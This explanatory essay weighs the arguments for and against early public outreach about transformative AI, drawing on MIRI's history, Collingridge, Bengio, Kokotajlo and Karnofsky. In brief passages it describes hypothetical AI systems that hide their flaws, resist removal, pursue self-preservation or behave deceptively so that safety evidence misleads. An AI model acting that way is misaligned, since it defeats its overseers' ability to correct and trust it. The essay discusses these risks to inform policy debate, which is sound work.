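# Public awareness of transformative AI and societal preparedness: the arguments for and against early outreach

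## The question, its terms and its history

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people who expect it think governments and other institutions are not ready, but they disagree about whether to tell the general public early. One side holds that institutions cannot prepare for a change that voters have never heard of, so anyone who sees it coming should tell people plainly and soon. The other side fears that public alarm would draw more developers into a race to build the technology, or push legislators into premature and misdirected bans and rules. They would rather work on the technical problems and talk to the few people who make the decisions. Some people, many of them at AI companies, think society learns best by using AI systems as companies release them.

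The dispute is older than ChatGPT. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California. MIRI later gave up public outreach and then resumed it.

### Terms

The definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky meant future AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This defines the technology by its effects and leaves open how it works. Superintelligence is instead defined by ability, and means AI that exceeds human ability in most or all intellectual fields. A system that did most office work but could not run a laboratory might be transformative without being superintelligent. Many writers also use "artificial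 general intelligence" (AGI), which means roughly AI that can do whatever intellectual work a person can.

Awareness means having heard that transformative AI may come and may be dangerous. Someone who heard part of a radio interview about AI and human extinction, but cannot repeat any of the argument, is aware. Understanding means being able to say how the danger would arise and what would reduce it. Someone with understanding can explain, for example, why developers cannot reliably check what goals a trained system has picked up, and what an outside test before release would miss. Salience is how high people rank an issue among those that decide how they vote or act. AI is highly salient to a voter who puts it ahead of taxes and rents, even if his picture of the danger comes from a film. A campaign can raise any one of these without changing the others.

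Preparedness consists of laws, institutions, skills, research and defences that are in place before anyone needs them. An outsider should be able to check whether a law is in force, whether an agency has money and staff, and whether the people who would carry out an emergency plan have rehearsed it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which hired specialists from leading laboratories to evaluate AI models, is an agency of this kind. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, only partly meets the test for a law. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described EU plans to dilute and delay the Act, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that duties for high-risk systems had moved to December 2027 and August 2028. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* asked for an "off switch",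 meaning working procedures and controls on computing power that would let governments and laboratories halt dangerous AI development. This emergency plan is still on paper, and would count as preparedness once officials had built and tested it.

Preparedness can also lapse. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which included a transparency regime for AI. Majority support for regulation in polls is not yet preparedness, because it does not by itself change what any agency is able to do.

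Some further terms recur:

- Early outreach: deliberate efforts to inform the general public before the technology arrives.
- Expert persuasion: informing officials, scientists and company leaders while leaving the general public aside. Activists often call this the "inside game".
- Race: developers or states cutting safety work or time because they fear that a rival will be first. Ordinary competition is not enough.
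- Premature ban: a prohibition that legislators adopt before anyone understands its target well enough for the rule to reduce the danger at a reasonable cost.
- Attention hazard: the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for harm done by drawing notice to an idea, even one already public.
- Iterative deployment: releasing AI systems step by step so that society learns from using them.

### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

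"The public must know, or we will not be ready" can mean that public awareness is necessary, helpful or sufficient for preparedness, and these claims differ greatly in strength. If awareness is necessary, there is no preparedness without it, and one clear case of institutions getting ready while the public knew nothing would refute the claim. If awareness is helpful, preparedness is more likely or better with it. That claim can be true despite many exceptions, so testing it requires comparing cases with and without awareness. If awareness is sufficient, preparedness follows once people know, and one well-informed but unprepared society would refute the claim.

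MIRI's communications strategy shows how easily these claims can be confused. Its stated objective is to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, worldwide. MIRI wrote that legislators will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they come to understand that misaligned smarter-than-human systems (systems whose goals differ from what people want) would kill everyone. This makes policymakers' understanding both necessary and sufficient for such laws. For the general public, MIRI argues only that understanding would help, because elected officials want to please their constituents and regulation therefore becomes more likely as more people call for it.

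The "if" half of the claim, that understanding is enough, is the weaker one. Legislators who fully understand a danger can still lose a vote or fail to persuade a rival government to cooperate. They may also face well-funded opponents. According to Transformer, a network of political committees called Leading the Future set out in 2025 to support candidates who back the AI industry's agenda and oppose those who do not.

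Policies won by insiders are evidence against the claim that wide public awareness is necessary. Transformer credited insiders with Biden's order, the British institute and the AI Act's requirements for transparency and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. These counterexamples are imperfect. All of them took their final shape in 2023 or 2024, when ChatGPT had already put AI in the news, so the public had some awareness of it. The order has since been revoked and parts of the Act have been delayed by a year or more, as one would expect if rules without many voters behind them are easy to undo. A change of president explains the American case at least as well.

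### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the disagreement about timing goes back to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out in 1980. In its early stages a technology can be controlled, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

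*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains the mechanism. Early designs are still changing, and their effects appear only after firms have built them into products and sold them at scale, and people have arranged their lives around them. This process also creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is. The article distinguishes two conditions for managing a risk. The first is knowledge of what the risk is, what causes it and what would reduce it. The second is control, which covers technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support.

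A public outreach campaign can build political support while a technology is still young, when that support has the most effect, but it does little to help legislators work out which rules would work. Advocates of early outreach therefore tend to emphasize that control gets harder with time, while critics emphasize how little anyone yet knows.

The severity of the dilemma varies. Regulators have done well with new technologies whose harms run through familiar physical processes. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists know how to measure. Collingridge considered civilian nuclear power the worst example of his dilemma, yet the United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with a projected death toll of zero. According to the article, reactors are few, competent organisations run them, and engineers could build in many layers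 of safeguards. Control has been least successful where the causal mechanism is new, where the risk depends on how people and governments respond, and where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. Transformative AI seems to fit all of those descriptions. It does share one advantage with nuclear power, which is that a small number of organisations with very large computing facilities build the most capable systems. Proposals such as the off switch depend on this.

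Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer choices they could correct later, and avoid depending on a few very large, specialised installations. They could also draw on lessons from similar decisions about other technologies. His reasoning allows for early action, but it makes an early campaign for a reversible power, such as the ability to pause, easier to defend than one for a permanent prohibition.

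### From movement-building to research, 2000–2022

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute, which at first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Bourgon (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and that around 2003 the institute turned to what is now called alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want.

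For most of the next decade the institute tried to build an audience through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and LessWrong, a website about reasoning. In its *December 2012 Newsletter*, the Singularity Institute (2012) said it had spent twelve years largely on "movement-building" and had succeeded well enough to move to research. The following April, under its new name, MIRI (2013) explained that it would put less effort into public outreach because it was not clear that more would achieve much, and because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were taking up the work with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

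The year's results made the staff more confident in their choice. MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists general-audience talks at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and elsewhere, to audiences of 15 to 50, and two events that led to no major press stories even though staff had invited several major journalists. The reviewer blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what listeners already believed and what MIRI wanted to tell them. Indirect outreach worked better. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which teaches habits of reasoning and contains little about MIRI's mission, had become the most common way new donors and researchers first came across the organisation.

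Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. MIRI had planned to help promote it to researchers, because it was a scholarly monograph, but the book became a New York Times bestseller and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

Funders had similar priorities. Open Philanthropy warned in an early overview that rapid progress could leave society "underprepared". It listed several remedies, including technical research, research in law, ethics, economics and policy, and education related to that research, but not a public campaign. According to Freitas-Groff in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, the predominant view as late as 2017 was that even outreach to elites should wait.

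Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, says people in the field kept quiet because they wanted to avoid the kind of public or political attention that might start a race towards superintelligence. It also says MIRI's leading figures for decades treated public persuasion as a distraction.

The documents from the time support little of this. In 2013 MIRI called public outreach "a major focus" of its past efforts, and neither of its two reasons for cutting back mentions a race. Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, did compare a possible AI arms race with the nuclear one, but he was writing about rivalry between states and the difficulty of treaties, not about what to tell the public. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, supplied much of the field's early funding. Dewey, in *Potential Risks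 from Advanced AI*, thought that effective altruists had historically given less emphasis to how powerful actors might react to the prospect of AGI. This would be odd if the community had stayed silent mainly as a precaution against such reactions.

Still, some writers in these circles warned against popularising talk of an arms race, and anyone who kept quiet for fear of an attention hazard had good reason not to say so publicly. So Transformer may well be right about individuals. For MIRI, however, the motive on record is that outreach was not working and others could do it better.

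### Going public, 2023–2026

In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter called for a moratorium on developing the most powerful AI systems. The same month, Yudkowsky argued in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) concluded that the March letter had drawn headlines but done nothing to slow AI down, which suggests that attention alone is not enough.

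The field had made few plans for this moment. The online post *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* asks why nobody had spent the 2010s on media training and on explanatory material for every level of education.

MIRI's staff were surprised by how receptive people were. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and when Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, attended a Senate forum on AI, the majority leader opened it by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research because a technical solution in time seemed less likely than before, and because the moderate success of its public statements had made further outreach seem more promising. He called the plan very unlikely to work, but more likely to than any other he knew of. His post also includes a colleague's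 dissenting view that MIRI would achieve more by giving company leaders, regulators and government science advisers better technical arguments than by addressing the public with philosophical ones.

So MIRI's retreat in 2013 and its return ten years later both turned in large part on a judgement about whether anyone would listen.

The new effort started small, with two people on MIRI's communications team at the beginning of 2024. In the strategy it published that May, MIRI rejected advice to be more diplomatic, asked insiders who had "largely kept silent" to start talking to friends and family, and proposed a short book for general readers. It ruled out investing in protests as unsuited to its strengths. By December, MIRI (2024) was describing extinction as extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the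 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025.

Others protested in public. In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. In March 2026 he organised Stop the AI Race, a protest that gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Soares spoke there. Transformer put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky had met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

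On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a twenty-year-old man who had written online about extinction from AI. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence.

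## The case for telling the public early

People who want to tell the public early seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Assembled from what several of them have written, the strongest version rests on five claims:

1. Laws, agencies and research programmes take years to build.
2. Safety measures that cost companies money need voters behind them, because the industry is organised and the public is not.
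3. People who bear a risk have a claim to be asked about it.
4. When only insiders know what a developer is doing, nobody outside can correct their mistakes.
5. No unmistakable signal will arrive in time, so anyone who waits for one will wait too long.

The claims about slow institutions and missing signals are reasons to start early, but someone could accept both and still talk only to ministers and company leaders. The claims about voters, consent and outside correction are the reasons to include the general public.

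### Slow institutions

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, began warning the public in 2023. A year later, he responded in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* to people who say that nobody can regulate AGI before it exists. He wrote that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties take many years and sometimes decades to create. He and most other AI researchers had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away, and AGI could also arrive sooner than they expect.

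If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and bring into force, it will be ready in time only if governments begin at least ten years before they need it. Since they do not know that date, each year of delay adds to the chance of being late. Beginning early also has a downside. Bengio accepts that caution might slightly delay a cure for cancer, but he thinks the delay is worthwhile. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction.

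PauseAI applies the same reasoning to movements. In a 2026 appeal for funds, it argued that a sudden political opportunity helps only people who have already organised. A group that starts recruiting on the day of a disaster will still be getting organised when legislators vote.

However, some institutions have moved fast. President Biden's executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute both came within a year of ChatGPT's release. Early rules may also be the wrong ones, as Collingridge warned. Bengio addresses part of this problem by proposing laws that state principles and let a regulator adapt the details, as American law does for aviation. Long lead times are a good reason to start preparing now but a weaker reason to tell the public, because much of the early work, such as training people to evaluate AI models, depends more on a budget and a minister's approval than on public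 opinion.

### Votes against money

A rule requiring outside tests before each AI release would cost a handful of companies a great deal, and they can work out how much, so they hire lobbyists. Everyone else would gain a somewhat lower chance of disaster, which few people will write to a legislator about. The campaign group PauseAI UK concludes that "deep buy-in across the public" is necessary to overcome industry lobbying.

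The AI industry's political network, Leading the Future, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. Bengio says technology lobbyists have deflected or watered down attempts at legislation in many countries. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence through persuasion alone, and must ally with groups of voters who can give them power.

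PauseAI's *Theory of Change* explains how public concern is supposed to become policy. PauseAI thinks no country will pause alone while others race, so it wants an international treaty. A small group of countries would start negotiations, probably at a summit, and others would join later, as happened with the treaties banning blinding laser weapons and ozone-damaging CFCs. PauseAI expects that getting politicians to start will take public awareness, then public support, and finally a sense among politicians that they are responsible for solving the problem. Its volunteers recruit members, write to and meet politicians, and hold protests. Even small protests can draw good press coverage because the subject is still new. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, takes a simpler approach and tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing the public debate.

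Getting from public support to politicians feeling responsible looks like the hardest step. Most voters can favour a treaty without any particular politician believing that he must act, and PauseAI lobbies largely to convince individual politicians that they must.

But campaigners can also go to politicians directly, as ControlAI, a group that warns about superintelligence, has done in Britain. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reported that in little more than a year the group had briefed over 150 lawmakers, and that 112 had backed its campaign on binding regulation and extinction risk. ControlAI reached lay people through advertisements, but it reached the politicians mainly through unsolicited emails, without the backing of a mass movement.

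The result is evidence against the claim that legislators will not listen until their voters demand it. It is weaker evidence about politically difficult measures, because a lawmaker gives up very little by supporting a campaign compared with voting for a law that rich companies are fighting. Public support probably matters most when legislators vote on such laws, and again when a new government considers repealing them.

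### The claim to be asked

John Sherman worked in television and video production for decades and knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. He now runs the AI Risk Network, which explains extinction risk to general audiences. According to Transformer, he objects that companies are changing society without anyone's consent, using systems that their own builders do not understand. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains online video makers to cover AI safety, argues that people who have no voice in designing a solution have little reason to think it will benefit them.

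Bengio asks who should decide whether companies publish the code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of very capable systems. The decision has to fall to either chief executives or democratically elected governments, and he thinks it is obvious to anyone who believes in democracy that it should be the governments.

Unlike the others, the claim about consent does not depend on outreach making anyone safer. A patient has a right to hear about the risks of an operation even if hearing about them does not improve the result. Evidence that public campaigns achieve little would not refute this claim.

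Yoshua Bengio has kept speaking about catastrophe from AI, although some people have asked him to stop because they fear the subject will take attention away from the harm AI already does to human rights. He replied that democracies hold many discussions at once, and that nobody asks climate campaigners to be quiet because child labour also needs attention. He would understand the request if those making it had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible, but he sees plausible ways for an AI system to acquire a goal of preserving itself, the simplest being that a person gives it one. He thinks the stakes would deserve attention even at a low probability, and people inside the leading companies have said that AGI may be only a few years off. He also considers people's ability to control their own future a human right, and expects both camps to want much the same public oversight of AI.

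Consent means little without understanding, and the commentator Anton Leicht, a critic of mass outreach, doubts that people are good at closing the huge gap in knowledge he sees between insiders and everyone else. Elected governments also accept risks on behalf of their citizens all the time, so a well-briefed parliament might satisfy Bengio's test even if most voters remained unaware. A defender of early outreach can answer that voters cannot hold a government to account for a decision they have never heard of. But neither a briefed parliament nor informed voters would do much for people in countries with no leading AI company, who would share the risk without having a vote over the governments that could reduce it.

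If public alarm sped up an AI race, telling people about the danger would also increase it, and the duty to inform would conflict with the duty not to cause harm. Whether alarm would have this effect is an empirical question that arguments from consent cannot settle.

### Outside correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, makes the fullest argument about secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025). He thought there was a good chance that before 2030 a company would train AGI that matched the best humans. He predicted that, by default, the company's leaders would keep it secret for months while they used it to automate their own research. He guessed that companies were already announcing new capabilities three to nine months after they first existed.

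Company leaders would have reason to keep quiet, because news of the project might provoke a public backlash, spur rivals to race harder to catch up, or lead opponents to shut it down. Kokotajlo thinks they would still tell the White House, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, while one whom the company had already told would see the whistleblower as a traitor. Keeping the project secret from everyone else would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the new system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of those people's worries to take seriously.

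Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, did calculations, argued, and concluded that it was safe. He expects equally grave arguments inside an AGI project, with fewer calculations and more speculation. He worries most about a flaw that leads a system to hide the flaw or resist its removal. Once such a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to a company's computers, a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic. He expects at least a few such failures in hurried and largely automated research. Even if the system were safe, the same small group would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

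Kokotajlo once thought that openness would intensify the race and let whoever cut the most corners win. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless of what anyone announced. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, and points out that the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

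The openness he wants has limits. He would keep the weights of the best models away from terrorists while telling the public what those models can do. He suggests that companies:

- promise not to train AGI in secret, and publish the scores of their best internal systems once they pass agreed thresholds;
- give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use;
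- publish a "safety case", a document explaining why the company believes it is not endangering people, and let employees criticise it in public without prior approval.

He thinks this would put ten to a thousand times more brainpower into finding faults. He admits it would also give some dangerous people information sooner, and says he is not confident in the details.

Other evidence supports his concern that so few people can check the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that less than a decade ago a university could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors. Companies now build the leading models in private and do a growing share of the safety research. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a survey of 17 specialists, respondents disagreed widely about the field's mistakes. Excessive theorising was among the most common answers, and Transformer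 reports that insularity was another. One respondent, Daniel Filan, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

Two parts of Kokotajlo's scenario are open to doubt. One commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought a sudden private leap was unlikely and expected strong competition instead. If several companies are closely matched, each has to sell its best work quickly, and customers will see roughly what the systems can do. Kokotajlo's argument about spying also fits China better than it fits other American companies, which have no equivalent of the Soviet intelligence service and might learn a good deal from published scores.

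His proposals would also inform researchers far more than they would inform voters. Ten thousand academics with access to a model could catch many errors while most of the country knew nothing about it. But companies have little reason to accept such terms unprompted, so his plan probably needs public pressure at the start, even if experts do most of the checking.

### Waiting for an alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room as it filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students sitting alone reported it 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, used the experiment to explain why people put off thinking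 about AGI. In his account, they see that others look calm and stay calm themselves. He argued that a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, only warning signs whose meaning people could always dispute.

Yudkowsky's historical evidence is that inventors have misjudged how close they were to success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Outsiders know less than the leading team, so they will be even more surprised. Yudkowsky also described a conference panel whose members agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they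 were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

Yudkowsky also drew on a survey of machine-learning researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Respondents who were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others, randomly assigned to a question about every task instead, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that nobody had a real estimate. Readers of his essay pointed out that the occupations group had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, which may have pushed its final answer later.

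Yudkowsky wanted people to start alignment research instead of saying "later", and advocates of public outreach have extended his argument to voters and governments. But he also thought that institutions that ignore a clear danger today will handle the next warning just as badly. If he is right about that, an early campaign aimed at the same institutions may fail too.

The best reply comes from Grace (2021), who doubts that alarms of this kind exist even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats even though a real alarm was ringing. She thinks embarrassment slows people down but doesn't stop them from acting. As evidence accumulates and the conversation grows more serious, a few people speak up early despite looking silly, which makes it easier for others to follow. A summary of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, lists dangers that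 people came to treat with caution although no single event made it socially acceptable to worry, including the ozone hole, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms).

Events since 2017 have mostly supported Grace's view. By the time of the 2023 extinction statement and the Senate forum, worry about AI had become respectable, though no one had built an undisputed AGI. Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain open to argument. He expected prominent researchers to be convinced only when a machine seemed clever in conversation, by which time it would already be AGI. Experts continued to disagree even after ChatGPT could converse fluently.

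In Grace's account, there is no sharp deadline for outreach, since people who start late may still do some good. But her account also makes early speakers more important, because it holds that public discussion shifts when somebody is willing to speak first.

### Who speaks if the worried stay silent

Transformer warns that if people who fear superintelligence do not address the public, industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals will. The five claims leave out this risk. McCoy told the magazine that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the law. It is probably too late to keep the public out of the matter, because Americans have already formed opinions. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cites, voters' net view of AI was worse than their view of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

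The evidence that silence caused all this is weaker. Leading the Future exists to resist regulation, so a louder safety movement might only have made it spend money sooner. Parents' objections to a data centre behind a school have nothing to do with whether researchers told them about superintelligence. The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's house had clearly heard the warnings.

Transformer argues that the attack happened because the field sounded the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn fear and anger into political action. It points to climate campaigners, who have warned of a threat to human existence for decades without a comparable rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is loose, but if it holds, informing people without organising them carries its own risk, and anyone who wants to warn the public also has to give people something lawful and useful to do.

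### An informed public or an angry one

Advocates of early outreach disagree about what the public should know. MIRI and ControlAI want people to be told plainly about the risk of extinction. Some people advised ControlAI to focus on current issues instead, but Alfour says the response of British lawmakers proved that advice wrong. Kokotajlo wants outsiders who can read a safety case and find flaws in it.

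Sherman cares about extinction too, but he thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". He would go to parents worried about their children, neighbours of data centres, and anyone else with a complaint. The Seismic Foundation's 2025 poll, which Transformer cites, suggests a reason for this approach, since extinction came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy calls worries about jobs, surveillance and children the symptoms, and unaccountable investors and executives the disease. PauseAI is somewhere between the two positions. PauseAI UK organised a march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, which drew equal numbers from each group. But PauseAI objects when journalists call it "anti-AI", as a reader of Transformer pointed out.

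Some people go further and welcome almost any hostility to AI, even from those who don't understand alignment. They reason that the public is better at stopping things than at starting them. Opposition over jobs or electricity bills makes every new project politically riskier, and a company that expects opposition may spend more on safety, or at least on appearing safe.

It could also work badly. A person who hates AI because he thinks it is useless hype has no reason to support a treaty on superintelligence, and may suspect that the warnings are advertising. Angry people can also support a measure because it addresses a different grievance. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released an AI Data Center Moratorium Act, and Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* said the populist moment was not quite going as AI safety advocates might have hoped.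 A moratorium might slow the growth of computing power, but if most of its supporters cared about water and noise, companies could win them over with quieter buildings and carry on.

The arguments for early outreach differ in how much they require the public to understand. Votes against a lobby count the same whatever the voters' reasons. But people can only give consent or correct mistakes from outside if they know roughly what they are consenting to or correcting, and anger about something else does not give them that knowledge.

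The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement. Clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the technology down once they learned of the risk. The nonprofit parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him.

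## The case against early mass outreach

Early outreach could intensify the race to build AI or lead to bad policy, and either could happen without the other. A campaign could lead to a useless law without making any developer hurry, and a speaker who never mentioned legislation could still persuade a government to fund a national AI project.

### How a warning can recruit a competitor

Holden Karnofsky, who defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy in 2016, explained the worry about a race in a 2023 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. He imagines someone trying to persuade a friend to care about the risks of AI. The friend has to accept that AI could become enormously powerful within our lifetimes, and that building it too fast or too carelessly could be dangerous. He won't care about the danger of something he thinks is a toy,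 so the conversation has to start with AI's power, which is also easier to understand. As a result, he comes to believe that AI will be tremendously important before he understands why haste would be dangerous. He decides that the people or countries he likes must build it first, and tries to help them.

The trouble in this story arises because the friend is only half persuaded, not because anyone lies or means harm. He would have left AI alone if he had heard nothing, and he might have urged caution if he had understood everything. Mass outreach seems especially likely to leave people half persuaded, because a headline or a one-minute video has room for little more than the claim about power.

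Karnofsky says he has seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but says he should not give examples. Readers therefore cannot judge how common it is, or whether the people involved would have started building anyway.

He calls the friend's attitude the "competition" frame. People who adopt it care most about who builds powerful AI first, because the government or company in the lead would make many of the crucial decisions that follow. They may want more investment in AI in less authoritarian countries, or faster progress at companies with wise leaders. People who adopt the "caution" frame worry most that a hurried transition will ruin things for everyone. AI systems might form dangerous goals and defeat humanity, or people might race to seize power and lock in their own values. People who favor caution want more trust between the major powers, less investment in AI research,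 and common standards and monitoring.

In an earlier post, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky explained why he expected people to overrate competition. People find it more exciting to help the good side beat the bad side than to avert an impersonal disaster, and they are too sure which side is good. They can also make money by speeding up a favourite company. Falling behind a frightening rival is easier to fear than a machine with the wrong goals, which sounds like *The Terminator*.

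Even so, he gives serious weight to both frames. Which one deserves more weight depends partly on how hard alignment is, and specialists disagree about that. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. Karnofsky also accepts that a cautious person might decide to hurry, to gain a lead big enough to slow down later. So the friend could fully understand both claims and still decide to build AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and their companies continued to develop AI afterwards.

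Karnofsky worries most about officials, especially in national security. He thinks governments are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and take less interest in dangers that threaten the whole world. This is a problem for critics who would replace public outreach with expert persuasion, because private briefings for defence officials would reach the people he expects to conclude that they must build transformative AI first, and those officials control large budgets.

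### The messages Karnofsky would and would not spread

Karnofsky would rather people did not spread either of two messages by itself: that powerful AI is coming soon and will matter enormously, or that AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how. Calling AI dangerous implies that it is powerful, so the second message can attract the same people as the first, those who want to build it. A vague warning also leaves people too easy to reassure. Suppose that after some alarming incidents, companies train their systems until the bad behaviour seems to stop. People who never learned that a system might hide its behaviour will think the problem is solved and want to proceed at full speed.

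He would be glad to see these messages spread:

- Misaligned AI would threaten all humans, including the people who built it.
- AI systems might behave deceptively, so evidence that they are safe could mislead.
- Developers should have to demonstrate that a powerful system is safe before they deploy it.
- Alignment research is good for society and interesting in its own right.
- Companies and other institutions may need to act in unusual ways, and not simply follow commercial incentives.
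- The world is not ready.

The message that AI could turn on its own builders probably does the most to discourage a race, since anyone who believes it has nothing to gain by finishing first. By that standard, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is a much safer slogan than "AI is the biggest deal ever!", one of Karnofsky's examples of what not to shout. But a good slogan isn't enough for Karnofsky, who wants people to be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. He thinks this usually takes repeated conversations with someone they know, and few mass campaigns could achieve it.

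Karnofsky still favours outreach. He rejects the argument that efforts to raise awareness have so far done more harm than good by attracting investment in AI. Without those efforts, he thinks, there would be almost no awareness of the major risks and no community working on them. The world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but he judges that it would have been worse off on balance. This comparison is hypothetical, and he does not estimate how much time was lost.

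Holden Karnofsky took precautions with his blog series on "the most important century". He raised the problem of misaligned AI before he discussed how soon transformative AI might come, and he chose a title that he expected to excite the wrong people less than the right ones. He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them. He does not claim to be sure that he got the balance right.

The case for staying silent has weakened since he wrote. AI companies now tell customers and investors every day how powerful their products are, so the public will hear that AI is powerful whether or not people worried about it speak up. If those people kept quiet, the public would mostly miss the harder claim, that AI is dangerous.

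### Attention hazards

The idea that discussion can be dangerous even when it reveals no secrets goes back to Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways true information can cause harm. One of these is what Bostrom calls the attention hazard. A person who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and public discussion can help him find a good one. If experts concentrate on defending against viruses, for example, he may infer that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives.

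Karnofsky's friend wants to help, unlike Bostrom's attacker, but attention affects both in a similar way. The friend could have spent his career on many things, and the conversation pointed him to AI. This effect should be largest when few people are already paying attention to AI. By 2026 no major government or technology company needed to be told that AI was worth building, but more publicity might still draw in investors, students or smaller states.

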